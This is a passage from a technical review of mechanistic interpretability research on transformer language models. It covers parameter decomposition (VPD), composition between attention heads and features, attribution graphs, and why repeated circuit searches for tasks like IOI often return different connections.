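A piece with importance 1 must be kept in full, while a piece with importance 0 can be kept, shrunk or removed. The output should remain nearly the same for every permitted combination. There are far too many combinations to test them all, so training uses random ones and searches for those that change the output most. Further terms in the training objective favour decompositions that need few pieces at a time.

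Removing all the unneeded pieces at once would be a much weaker test. Suppose one piece adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the logit by 3, so VPD has to count both as important. The stricter test also rules out decompositions that have one invented piece for each training text, where that piece produces the right output for its text and all the others are declared unimportant. Such a decomposition would pass the weaker test perfectly while revealing nothing about how the network works. It fails the stricter test because some of the other invented pieces stay active and interfere.

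Bushnaq and colleagues used VPD to decompose the 28 million non-embedding parameters of a 67-million-parameter language model with four layers and six heads per layer. About 10,000 pieces were in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each position. In separate runs, they varied the number of available pieces by a factor of eight, and the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000. This suggests that the number of pieces in use isn't simply a result of how many the researchers allowed.

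One of their examples shows how much the choice of test matters. After "The princess lost", the full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers searched twice for the pieces behind this prediction, first with only the weaker test and then with the stricter one.

| Pieces marked as important | Probability of "her" with the rest removed | Probability with the rest in a damaging combination |
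|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The six pieces alone produce the answer, even more confidently than the full model does, but they leave out the pieces that suppress competing predictions. *Linkpost interpreting language model parameters* says that such results cast doubt on the subnetworks that most other methods find. Wang and colleagues used the weaker kind of test on the isolated IOI circuit, knocking out all the heads outside it at once. Their greedy search for damaging removals covered only heads inside the circuit. Bushnaq and colleagues' examples don't include IOI, so they don't show how that circuit would perform under the stricter test.

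VPD doesn't fully meet its own standard. Against a 20-step search, the altered model's predictions differed from the original's by 0.83 nats on average. After 320 steps, the difference was about 40 nats, so altering some combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces completely changes the output. Bushnaq and colleagues want much more robustness than this, but they don't think perfect robustness is desirable, because a strong enough search can exploit tiny effects that never matter in practice.

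### Previous-token behaviour in several heads

The model stores the query matrices of all six heads in a layer as one matrix, and does the same for the keys. A query piece therefore reads a single direction from the residual stream, but its output has six blocks, one for each head. Most query and key pieces in the second layer (numbered layer 1) have weight in every head, and none is confined to a single head.

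Bushnaq and colleagues call this only weak evidence of distributed computation. A piece spans all the heads by default, and VPD doesn't specifically encourage it to stay within one head. A query piece can also have weight in a head without affecting where that head attends, because it has an effect only if the keys contain something it matches. To show that a computation is spread across heads, researchers have to identify the computation and test it.

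They did this for attention to the previous token. One head in layer 1 is a previous-token head by the usual standard, since it gives about 60% of its attention to the token just before the current one. Several other heads in the layer also attend there, though less strongly. The two largest pieces in the layer's query and key matrices, q:316 and k:329, are important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens. Their interaction raises attention scores in several heads, most at short distances.

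When the researchers removed q:316, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended there strongly. Removing any other query piece had no distinguishable effect on average attention. But q:316 also interacts with a key piece for punctuation and line breaks, so removing it disrupts more than one behaviour. In a more specific test, the researchers subtracted only the contribution of the pair q:316 and k:329, which is possible because each head's attention score is a sum over pairs of query and key pieces. Attention to recent tokens disappeared across the heads. Both tests measure attention, not the model's predictions, but they are good evidence that several heads share a mechanism that determines where they attend.

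The heads' OV circuits mostly read from directions that overlap about as much as random ones would, or slightly less. Bushnaq and colleagues cautiously conclude that the heads bring forward different information from the same place, perhaps because one head can't carry it all.

The induction example shows how this would affect a diagram of heads. Suppose we replace the previous-token head with two heads that both attend to the previous token. One copies only the tokens A and B into the second slot, and the other copies only C and D. Each has a K-composition score of 0.5 with the induction head, the same as the original head. On A B C A, removing the head for A and B breaks the prediction, while removing the other has no effect. On C D A C, the results are reversed. A researcher who studied only one of these texts would draw one correct arrow but miss that the head it starts from performs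 only half of a single, more general operation.

Some behaviours are spread across fewer heads. Another query piece, q:308, is active on verbs such as "is" and helps the model recognize phrases like "there is" and "it is". Most of its weight is in one head, a second head has some of the rest, and the others have almost none.

### Pieces that compose across layers

The model can also close brackets. After "< u , v", it gives ">" a probability of 0.547. Bushnaq and colleagues traced the important pieces for this prediction through two attention layers. At "v", layer 1 receives information from "<". Some of its output enters query pieces in layer 2, which interact with key pieces for opening brackets and other delimiters at "<".

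This is Q-composition between pieces rather than heads. The layer 1 output piece that contributes most to these queries is active on markup and code in general, while the one that responds to unclosed angle brackets contributes only a little. Removing layer 1's attention output at "v" reduced the probability of ">" to 0.015, but this doesn't isolate the Q link because the same output can also reach the answer through MLP layers.

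VPD can represent all three forms of composition, since it has separate pieces for queries, keys and values. Bushnaq and colleagues haven't yet investigated whether pieces in different layers form something like virtual attention heads. Their method groups pieces into larger parts only if they are important at the same token position, so it can miss operations such as induction, in which one position supplies the query and another the key.

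Another limitation is that their connection strengths come from derivatives, which measure the effect of a very small change. Softmax can make this misleading. In the induction example, a matching score of 5 gives B a weight of 0.98, and the weight then rises by only about 0.019 for each unit added to the score. Multiplying this by 5 gives the match an attribution of about 0.10, but removing the match lowers the weight on B by 0.73. A connection can therefore look weak because it has already pushed the weight close to its maximum.

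### Attribution graphs with fixed attention

Other researchers decompose a model's activations instead of its weights. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced Anthropic's attribution graphs, whose nodes are features such as "this token is Sally" or "say Sally next". They train a substitute for the MLP layers, called a cross-layer transcoder, in which only a few features are active at once. For a given text, they hold the attention patterns and normalization fixed, so that each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features. These contributions are the edges of the graph.

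An edge can run through the OV circuits of one head or several in succession. The graph therefore includes V-composition, but each edge combines every route between its two features into a single number, so it doesn't show which heads moved the information or whether they formed a chain. The graph omits Q- and K-composition because their effects are already in the fixed attention patterns.

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the omission with induction. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from "Sally" in the first sentence to the prediction, but it doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it followed an earlier "Aunt". A two-head account of induction includes this step, so the researchers accept that one could see their method as a regression here. They found many texts for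 which the omission makes the graph "essentially useless".

Ameisen and colleagues warn that adding the QK circuits of individual heads to the graph could itself be misleading if the behaviour is spread over several heads, each with its own QK circuit.

### Explaining attention by pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, supplied much of what was missing. They write the residual stream at each position as a sum of features, where feature $f$ has direction $d_f$ and activation $\alpha_f$. A head's attention score from position $i$ to position $j$ then becomes

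$$s_{ij} = \sum_{f,g} \alpha_f^{\,i}\,\alpha_g^{\,j}\; d_f^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_g \;+\; \text{terms for biases and errors},$$

with $f$ on the query side and $g$ on the key side. This resembles Elhage and colleagues' expansion of the score into 169 terms. They labeled each term by the heads that wrote the two vectors, whereas Kamath and colleagues label it by what the vectors represent.

They also record how much each head contributes to an edge between features. This would be impractical for features several layers apart, because the number of possible chains of heads grows exponentially with the distance. So they place features after every layer and draw edges only between neighbouring layers. A V-composed pair of heads then appears as two edges with features in between, and describing it doesn't require a virtual head.

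From the second "Aunt", the important heads attend to "Sally" partly because it is a name and partly because it is the name of an aunt or uncle. The second kind of information is present at "Sally" because an earlier group of heads attended from "Sally" to the preceding "Aunt" and wrote features meaning that the previous token was "Aunt". This is K-composition between groups of heads, and the features describe what the first group passes to the second.

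To test this, the researchers suppressed the features for names of aunts and uncles at "Sally", but only where the chosen heads used them to decide where to attend. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. The researchers had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the model's heads, but on fewer than half as many when they held the attention of all the other heads fixed. They suspect that later heads compensate when their attention is free to change, as the backup heads do in GPT-2 small.

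The method explains attention scores better than attention weights, because a position's weight also depends on the scores of all the other positions, and the researchers have no automatic way to find the features that lower those scores. Their account of induction also leaves out the effect of token positions, and in a multiple-choice example they couldn't see the earlier steps because no feature captured some parts of the residual stream. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) divides a head's queries and keys into features in a different way, which also shows how much of the score remains unexplained.

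### The same links between different parts

In reply to the objection, these results suggest that pieces and features can replace heads as the parts that compose, but that what an earlier part writes must still enter a later attention layer's queries, keys or values. Which of these it enters matters whatever the parts are. For example, information about "Aunt" in the keys at "Sally" can draw attention to "Sally", while the same information in the values can only change what a head copies after attending there.

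The algebra supports this reply. Leave normalization aside, and let an output piece $c'$ in an earlier layer write direction $u_{c'}$ while a query piece $c$ in a later layer reads direction $v_c$. The strength of their link is the dot product $v_c^{\top}u_{c'}$. The link from an earlier head $a$ to the queries of a later head $b$ is a sum over such pairs,

$$W_Q^{b}\,W_O^{a} = \sum_{c,c'} u_c^{b}\,\bigl(v_c^{\top}u_{c'}\bigr)\,(v_{c'}^{a})^{\top},$$

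where the superscripts pick out the part of each piece that belongs to each head. The number in the middle doesn't depend on the heads at all. If both pieces have weight in all six heads of their layers, one link between pieces appears as 36 links between heads. A map of heads would include all 36 but wouldn't show that they are the same link.

Part of the reply is true by definition. Every attention layer has query, key and value matrices, and Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed each matrix separately, so every piece they found had to have one of these labels. But the architecture didn't guarantee that layer 1's output would trigger a search for opening brackets, or that Haiku's keys at "Sally" would encode that the previous token was "Aunt". These findings are about composition, and they don't depend on heads being the right parts.

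Heads are still units of the computation, even when they aren't units of function, because softmax acts on each head separately. How much a pair of pieces changes attention depends on the other scores in the same head, and those differ from head to head.

Heads are sometimes units of function too. Kamath and colleagues asked Haiku whether a banana is yellow and, separately, whether it is red. The first graph had features for a plausible statement and the second had features for an implausible one, but the features at "banana" that fed them didn't explain the difference. The heads did explain it, since one set carried information from "banana" when the colour fitted and another set carried it when the colour didn't. Scaling the output of a single head from either set was enough to reverse the model's answer. The same heads seemed to distinguish correct from incorrect sums.

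Luger and colleagues also found a link between two heads while working with features. In a text about a trip to Zambia, an earlier head attended from an "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and wrote features for Zambia at the position of "a". A later head, which often attends between places that don't belong together, read those features through its keys and attended strongly to the "a" from the unrelated "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. This replacement tests how the later head responds to different queries. The evidence for the K link is the match between what the earlier head writes and what the later head reads.

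The reply therefore defends composition in general, but whether it defends composition between heads depends on the case. An arrow between two heads describes a circuit well when those heads carry most of a signal and the arrow specifies which signal. It poorly describes the previous-token behaviour in Bushnaq and colleagues' model, where removing one query piece changes several heads and removing one head would remove several behaviours.

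Neither pieces nor features have yet been shown to be the right parts. The largest transcoder for Ameisen and colleagues' 18-layer model led to the same next token as the original on only half of a set of test texts, and VPD has been tested on only one language model of modest size. Williams and colleagues' view that different questions may call for different parts therefore still seems reasonable.

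In the IOI path-patching experiments, changing what the S-Inhibition Heads send to the Name Movers' queries changes the model's answer, whether or not heads are the best parts. But this connection carries at least two signals, one for the repeated name and one for its position, and Merullo and colleagues weakened it by deleting single directions from the weights. A finer decomposition would probably replace the connection with several Q links, some of which might also run through other heads.

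## Repeated circuit searches: whether the connections are unique and stable

Wang and colleagues traced the IOI circuit by hand, choosing at several points where to look next. Automated methods make it practical to repeat such a search with different sentences, settings or methods. Several studies from 2026 found that repeated searches often return substantially different connections, although we'd expect roughly the same ones if the connections behind a behaviour are a fact about the model.

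ACDC, a widely used search method, starts with every connection in the model and works backwards from the output. At each connection, it replaces the signal with the one from a corrupted text that lacks the information the task requires. If the model's output probabilities change by less than a set threshold, ACDC deletes the connection before testing the next one.

Suppose again that a model has two copies of the previous-token head that helps complete A B C A. Deleting the first copy's link to the induction head barely changes the prediction, so the search deletes it. Deleting the second copy's link as well would break the prediction, so the search keeps it. If the search tests the links in the opposite order, it keeps the first copy's link and deletes the second's. The two circuits share no link between heads, although the model and its behaviour are the same.

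### Two circuits for one behaviour

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found this kind of order effect on IOI sentences in GPT-2. They changed only the arbitrary order in which ACDC visits the heads within each layer. The resulting circuits had 353 connections on average. Together they contained 608 different connections, but only 174 appeared in every circuit.

In their main experiment, Chen and colleagues deliberately searched for different circuits. GPT-2 small has about 32,500 possible connections, of which 28,512 are the Q, K and V links between heads and the rest involve the embedding, the MLP layers or the output. The researchers trained a selection of connections so that the model would still prefer the correct name when every other connection carried zero, and would fail when it had only the connections outside the selection. They then repeated the search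 with a penalty for reusing connections. The two selections had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, or 4.1% of the distinct connections in the two combined. With either selection, the model chose the correct name every time.

Chen and colleagues conclude that these are distinct mechanisms, both active whenever the model runs normally, unlike backup heads that respond to damage. Their results make this hard to accept. About 93% of the connections in the second selection are outside the first, so if the second were a complete mechanism running alongside the first, the model should still do the task when the first is removed. But removing the first selection reduced accuracy to 46%, about the same as guessing between the two names. Either the 96 shared connections are essential, or the second selection works only when other connections that interfere with it are also removed.

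The small overlap is also larger than expected by chance. Two random selections of these sizes would share about 46 connections, half as many as the researchers found. In 20 searches that penalized overlap, 11 connections appeared every time, whereas random selection would be expected to produce none. These 11 alone were enough for the model to choose the correct name in over 90% of sentences. They look very much like a small common core, although Chen and colleagues emphasize that repeated searches don't converge on one.

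### A circuit with three connections

Starting from those 11 connections, Chen and colleagues searched for the smallest set that still worked. They found a chain of three connections: from the embedding to the first MLP layer, from that layer to the values of head 10.7, and from head 10.7 to the output. This circuit chose the correct name in 86.7% of sentences. It contains only one head, so it performs IOI without composition between heads.

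Head 10.7 is a Negative Name Mover, so it lowers the logits of the names it attends to and normally works against the correct answer. It probably helps here because its queries and keys receive no information about the sentence, so it attends equally to every position. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the head lowers "John" more and "Mary" ends up with the higher logit. The hand-built solution to the toy version of IOI also works by subtracting a name. If this explanation is right, the three connections produce the answer by a method the full model doesn't use, and this works only because the researchers have deleted everything that normally directs the head's attention.

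Chen and colleagues also tested whether the model needs these three connections. When they prohibited all three, their search found no IOI circuit with accuracy above 80%. But when they split the sentences by the order of the names and searched each group separately, they found good circuits without the three connections. They conclude that no connection is indispensable. However, splitting the sentences makes the task easier, because the answer is always the first name in one group and always the second in the other. A circuit could therefore copy the name from a fixed position without detecting which name repeats.

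In the full model, removing any one of the three connections left accuracy above 99%, while removing any two reduced it to about 31%. This is puzzling because the three connections form a chain, so removing one should be enough to break it.

Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect many circuits. Suppose four connections add 5, 4, 3 and 2 to the logit difference. The first and last add 7, and so do the middle two. With tens of thousands of connections, many subsets will have nearly equal sums, and the small differences between them won't change which name has the higher logit. The proof assumes that the contributions approximately add up. This is reasonable for direct contributions to the logits, but much less so for Q- and K-composition because of softmax. The theorem therefore applies best where the model is closest to an aggregate and its organization matters least.

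### What the search has to preserve

The overlap between circuits depends strongly on what researchers require of them. Chen and colleagues compared two requirements on IOI using Edge Pruning, another method that trains a selection of connections. The least similar pair of circuits shared 6.4% of their connections when the circuits only had to give the task's answer, and 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary.

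Chen and colleagues consider the stability in the second figure only apparent, because matching every probability retains connections unrelated to the task. But preferring "Mary" to "John" is a weak requirement, which even the three-connection chain usually meets. Matching all the probabilities rules out many circuits that reach the right answer differently from the model. The resulting circuit may include some irrelevant connections, but it is better evidence of how the model works.

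The circuit a search finds can also depend on the input. A faster method, which estimates the effect of every connection from gradients, returned different IOI circuits when only the names in the sentences changed. Since the names make no difference to the task, this suggests that the method is detecting something other than a general mechanism for IOI.

### One task with different words

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied the effect of the input more thoroughly. In their task, the model reads five words, a target word and ten distracting words. It then reads the first five words again and has to predict the target, much as an induction head does. They drew the words from four bands of training-data frequency, plus a frequency-weighted mixture. They ran ACDC on three samples from each of the five conditions in five Pythia models with 70 million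 to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

In the largest model, circuits from the same word-frequency band shared 38.5% of their connections on average, and circuits from different bands shared 36.6%. In the smallest model, the figures were 79.5% and 76.3%. Word frequency therefore made a small but measurable difference, but most of the variation also appeared between samples from the same band.

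To test whether the differences mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections common to all five conditions and added those found for only one band. Connections that performed an operation specific to rare words, for example, should help mainly with rare words. But accuracy on the other bands improved 81–97% as much as accuracy on the band the connections came from. The added connections were therefore useful across bands, although a comparison of the circuits would suggest that they were specific to one.

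The connections common to all five conditions were not enough by themselves, recovering only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in the largest model. Adding the connections found in three or four conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model except the smallest. We'd expect this if many individual connections have substitutes but the searches still find parts of the same mechanism.

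Previous-token heads were overrepresented in the common core, as were induction heads in the larger models. Heads with the standard induction pattern had higher K-composition scores with earlier previous-token heads than other heads in the same layers did. These scores are only approximate for Pythia, which uses rotary position encoding. Even so, the K-composition link between these two types of head seems much more stable than the full list of connections.

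A similar comparison on subject–verb agreement, where the model chooses between "is" and "are", also found different circuits that worked almost equally well across frequency bands. Bayat Makou and colleagues then checked that their test could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, copying from the text or recalling a memorized pair, depending on a cue at the start. Ablations had already shown that the rules relied on different components in six of the models. In these models, circuits for the same rule shared 79% of their connections, and circuits for different rules shared 21%. Connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

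In the largest Pythia model, the common core's accuracy was 85 percentage points higher when its components kept all their outgoing connections than when they kept only those listed in the circuit diagram. A test that keeps every outgoing connection can therefore confirm that the components are right even if the diagram omits most of the connections they need.

ACDC keeps or deletes each connection at all token positions together, so if two frequency bands used the same connection at different positions, the comparison would not detect the difference.

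### Different tasks with the same heads

An earlier study, *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023), found that a pattern of links can recur across tasks. It compared IOI with a task called Colored Objects in GPT-2 medium. In Colored Objects, the model might read that a table holds a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and then have to give the colour of the pencil. The researchers used path patching to select the most important 2% of heads at each stage. This gave 32 heads across the two tasks, of which 25 (78%) were in both circuits.

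The IOI and Colored Objects circuits have the same kinds of links, but these connect partly different heads. In both, duplicate-token and induction heads write to the values of a middle group of heads, which then write to the queries of the mover heads that copy the answer. In IOI, the middle group consists of inhibition heads, which steer the movers away from the repeated name, while in Colored Objects it consists of "content gatherer" heads, which steer the movers towards the right colour.

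Merullo and colleagues also used the IOI circuit to repair the Colored Objects circuit. GPT-2 medium gets only 49.6% of the Colored Objects questions right. Its inhibition heads are active on them but spread their signal over all the colours. When the researchers adjusted four heads to act more as they do in IOI, accuracy rose to 93.7%, and later heads responded as expected from the IOI circuit. This intervention is stronger evidence of a reused link than the 78% overlap, because it tests how the mover heads respond to the signal.

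In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) question whether shared components indicate a shared algorithm. They studied six tasks, including IOI, addition and science questions, in five models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters each. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of components with the highest estimated importance. They defined a task's circuit as the components selected in at least half of its examples.

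Whole heads and MLP layers were consistent within a task but not specific to it. With one estimation method, recurring components made up a median of 88.6% of an example's circuit. Removing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. Individual MLP neurons were more task-specific but less consistent. Removing a task's own neurons lowered its accuracy by 29.4 points more than removing another task's, but recurring neurons made up a median of only 3.9% of an example's circuit.

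Li and Subramani conclude that two circuits may overlap simply because every task needs certain components. This is a good reason not to infer too much from the 78% figure, but it is a weaker objection to the links that Merullo and colleagues traced. In one of the models, Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components common to all six tasks were MLP layers, while Merullo and colleagues counted only heads. Li and Subramani also treat a circuit as a set of components with whatever connections exist between them, so their results can't show whether particular links recur. Merullo and colleagues point to at least one contrasting case, a published circuit for comparing numbers in GPT-2 small that shares essentially no heads with the IOI circuit.

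Li and Subramani found that a circuit's components depended more on the estimation method than on the task. Circuits found for the same task with two different methods shared only 23% of their components, while circuits found for different tasks with a single method shared 56%.

### Backups and interactions

Searches that score components one at a time also have trouble with components that compensate for each other. Philosophers illustrate the problem with two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it instead, so comparing the outcomes with and without her throw suggests that her throw made no difference. If we hold fixed that Billy's rock never hits the bottle, the same comparison correctly shows that her throw did make a difference.

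In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) apply this remedy to heads by holding later heads at their normal outputs while they change an earlier one. Without this step, the backup name movers in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit had a measured effect of 0.74 and the primary ones only 0.14. With later heads held fixed, the primary heads scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. Wang and colleagues' path patching also held other heads fixed, which helps explain why it found the primary heads first.

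Vaidyanathan and colleagues built this idea into a search that scores whole sets of heads, starting with large sets and gradually shrinking them. They tested it on five tasks in each of three models. With one fixed configuration per model, the search did about as well as scoring each head exactly, one at a time. The average score for how much removing the circuit damaged the task was 0.65 for the search and 0.64 for exact scoring. Holding later heads fixed lowered all the scores in GPT-2 and Llama and improved only task specificity in Qwen3. Missed interactions can badly distort the ranking of particular heads, but correcting for them doesn't always produce a better circuit.

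The best circuit also depended on the measure. A rival method had the highest worst-case score, 0.42, when its circuit had to perform a task alone. But its worst specificity score was −0.03, so removing its circuit in that case damaged other tasks slightly more than the intended one.

### Whether a head's role carries over

Circuit diagrams usually label each head with a role. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) tested whether such labels hold when a head's output is moved to another prompt. It used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and questions about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times. In Qwen2.5-7B, ablating five heads reduced the log-probability of correct answers by 1.875 on time questions and by at most 0.486 on any other type. Restoring the most important head's normal output at the prompt positions repaired 82% of the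 damage. By the usual standards, this head appears to determine which operation the model performs on the times.

Quirke then moved the head's output from an addition prompt to a matching subtraction prompt. This raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, but output from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.338, so the head was not carrying an instruction to add. The full test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type, and none of those showed a clean transfer. The method detected transferable signals in some control experiments, but Quirke cautions that these don't establish that it would detect every such signal in a large model's heads.

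The IOI circuit does better on this point because the signal from its S-Inhibition Heads kept its meaning across sentences, at least within one kind of sentence. When Wang and colleagues inserted these heads' output from a sentence with the names in the opposite order, GPT-2 small switched to the wrong name.

Quirke's result also seems to conflict with one by Bayat Makou and colleagues, who swapped the residual stream at the final position between texts with words from different frequency bands. In every model except the smallest, the output followed the inserted stream at least 94% of the time. But they replaced the whole stream instead of a few heads' outputs, and the swap worked best in late layers, such as layer 21 of 24 in the largest model, where the stream probably already contained the answer. The experiment shows that models represent answers in the same way for common and rare words,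 but it gives much less evidence about how they compute those answers.

### Where the studies conflict

The overlap figures in the following table range from 4% to 78%. Each is the number of items the two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either circuit.

| Circuits compared | Items | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Two for IOI, with a penalty for overlap (Chen and colleagues) | Connections | 4.1% |
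| Least similar pair for IOI, preserving the task's answer (Chen and colleagues) | Connections | 6.4% |
| Least similar pair for IOI, preserving all probabilities (Chen and colleagues) | Connections | 34% |
| Copying task, same frequency band, largest model (Bayat Makou and colleagues) | Connections | 38.5% |
| Same task, two methods (Li and Subramani) | Heads and MLP layers | 23% |
| Different tasks, one method (Li and Subramani) | Heads and MLP layers | 56% |
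| IOI and Colored Objects (Merullo and colleagues) | Heads | 78% |

Much of the range comes from differences in what the studies compared and what their searches required. Two circuits can contain the same heads but different connections between them, so overlap tends to be higher for heads than for connections. The lowest figures also come from searches that required only the right answer. When the search had to preserve all the probabilities, Chen and colleagues' result was close to that of Bayat Makou and colleagues for their largest model, despite the different tasks and models. But these differences can't explain the low agreement between Li and Subramani's two methods, which they applied to the same components, tasks and models.

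### No organization, or one redundant mechanism?

Finding many subgraphs that would each produce a behaviour doesn't show that there is no fact about how the heads are organized for it, because what would be sufficient can differ from what actually happens in the model. A bridge with more cables than it needs could stand on many different subsets of them, yet engineers can still measure the load on each cable. Similarly, we can change one connection in the intact model and measure the effect. The result depends on the replacement signal, but not on which connections a search kept.

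To support the sceptic, researchers would need two circuits that differ on a definite point, such as whether a signal enters an induction head's queries or its keys. Both circuits would have to match the model's probabilities and intermediate activations, and predict the effects of new interventions equally well. Chen and colleagues' two IOI circuits don't meet this standard, because the search required only that each circuit score the right name above the wrong one.

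The other reading is that each search finds part of one mechanism with some spare connections. Researchers could test this by removing two circuits separately and then together. If the model has two independent routes, the behaviour should survive removing either circuit but not both. Bayat Makou and colleagues say they have evidence that the searches are unstable and that several subgraphs are sufficient, but not that the model contains independent routes. They say that removing several circuits would help settle this.

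The existing results are evidence against complete spare routes for the copying task. Removing any one of the 75 circuits while keeping the rest of the model reduced accuracy to at most 0.44%. This isn't conclusive, because corrupted signals in the removed connections might have disrupted a spare route. But together with the common core, it suggests that the redundancy is mostly local, with substitutes for individual connections around a mechanism that the circuits share.

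I would not extend this conclusion to every circuit that a search returns. The three-connection IOI circuit is probably not a partial description of the model's normal mechanism, because it appears to make head 10.7 do something it doesn't do in the full model. One could check for this by comparing each head's attention in the isolated circuit with its attention in the full model, and rejecting circuits where the two differ greatly.

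Comparing circuits by the roles of their heads would also help in studying composition. If one search finds a link from head 2.2 to an induction head and another finds a link from head 4.11, comparing individual connections gives two differences, even though both are K links from previous-token heads. Researchers could first group the heads by role, then repeat the search and check whether the same kinds of link recur at the same token positions.
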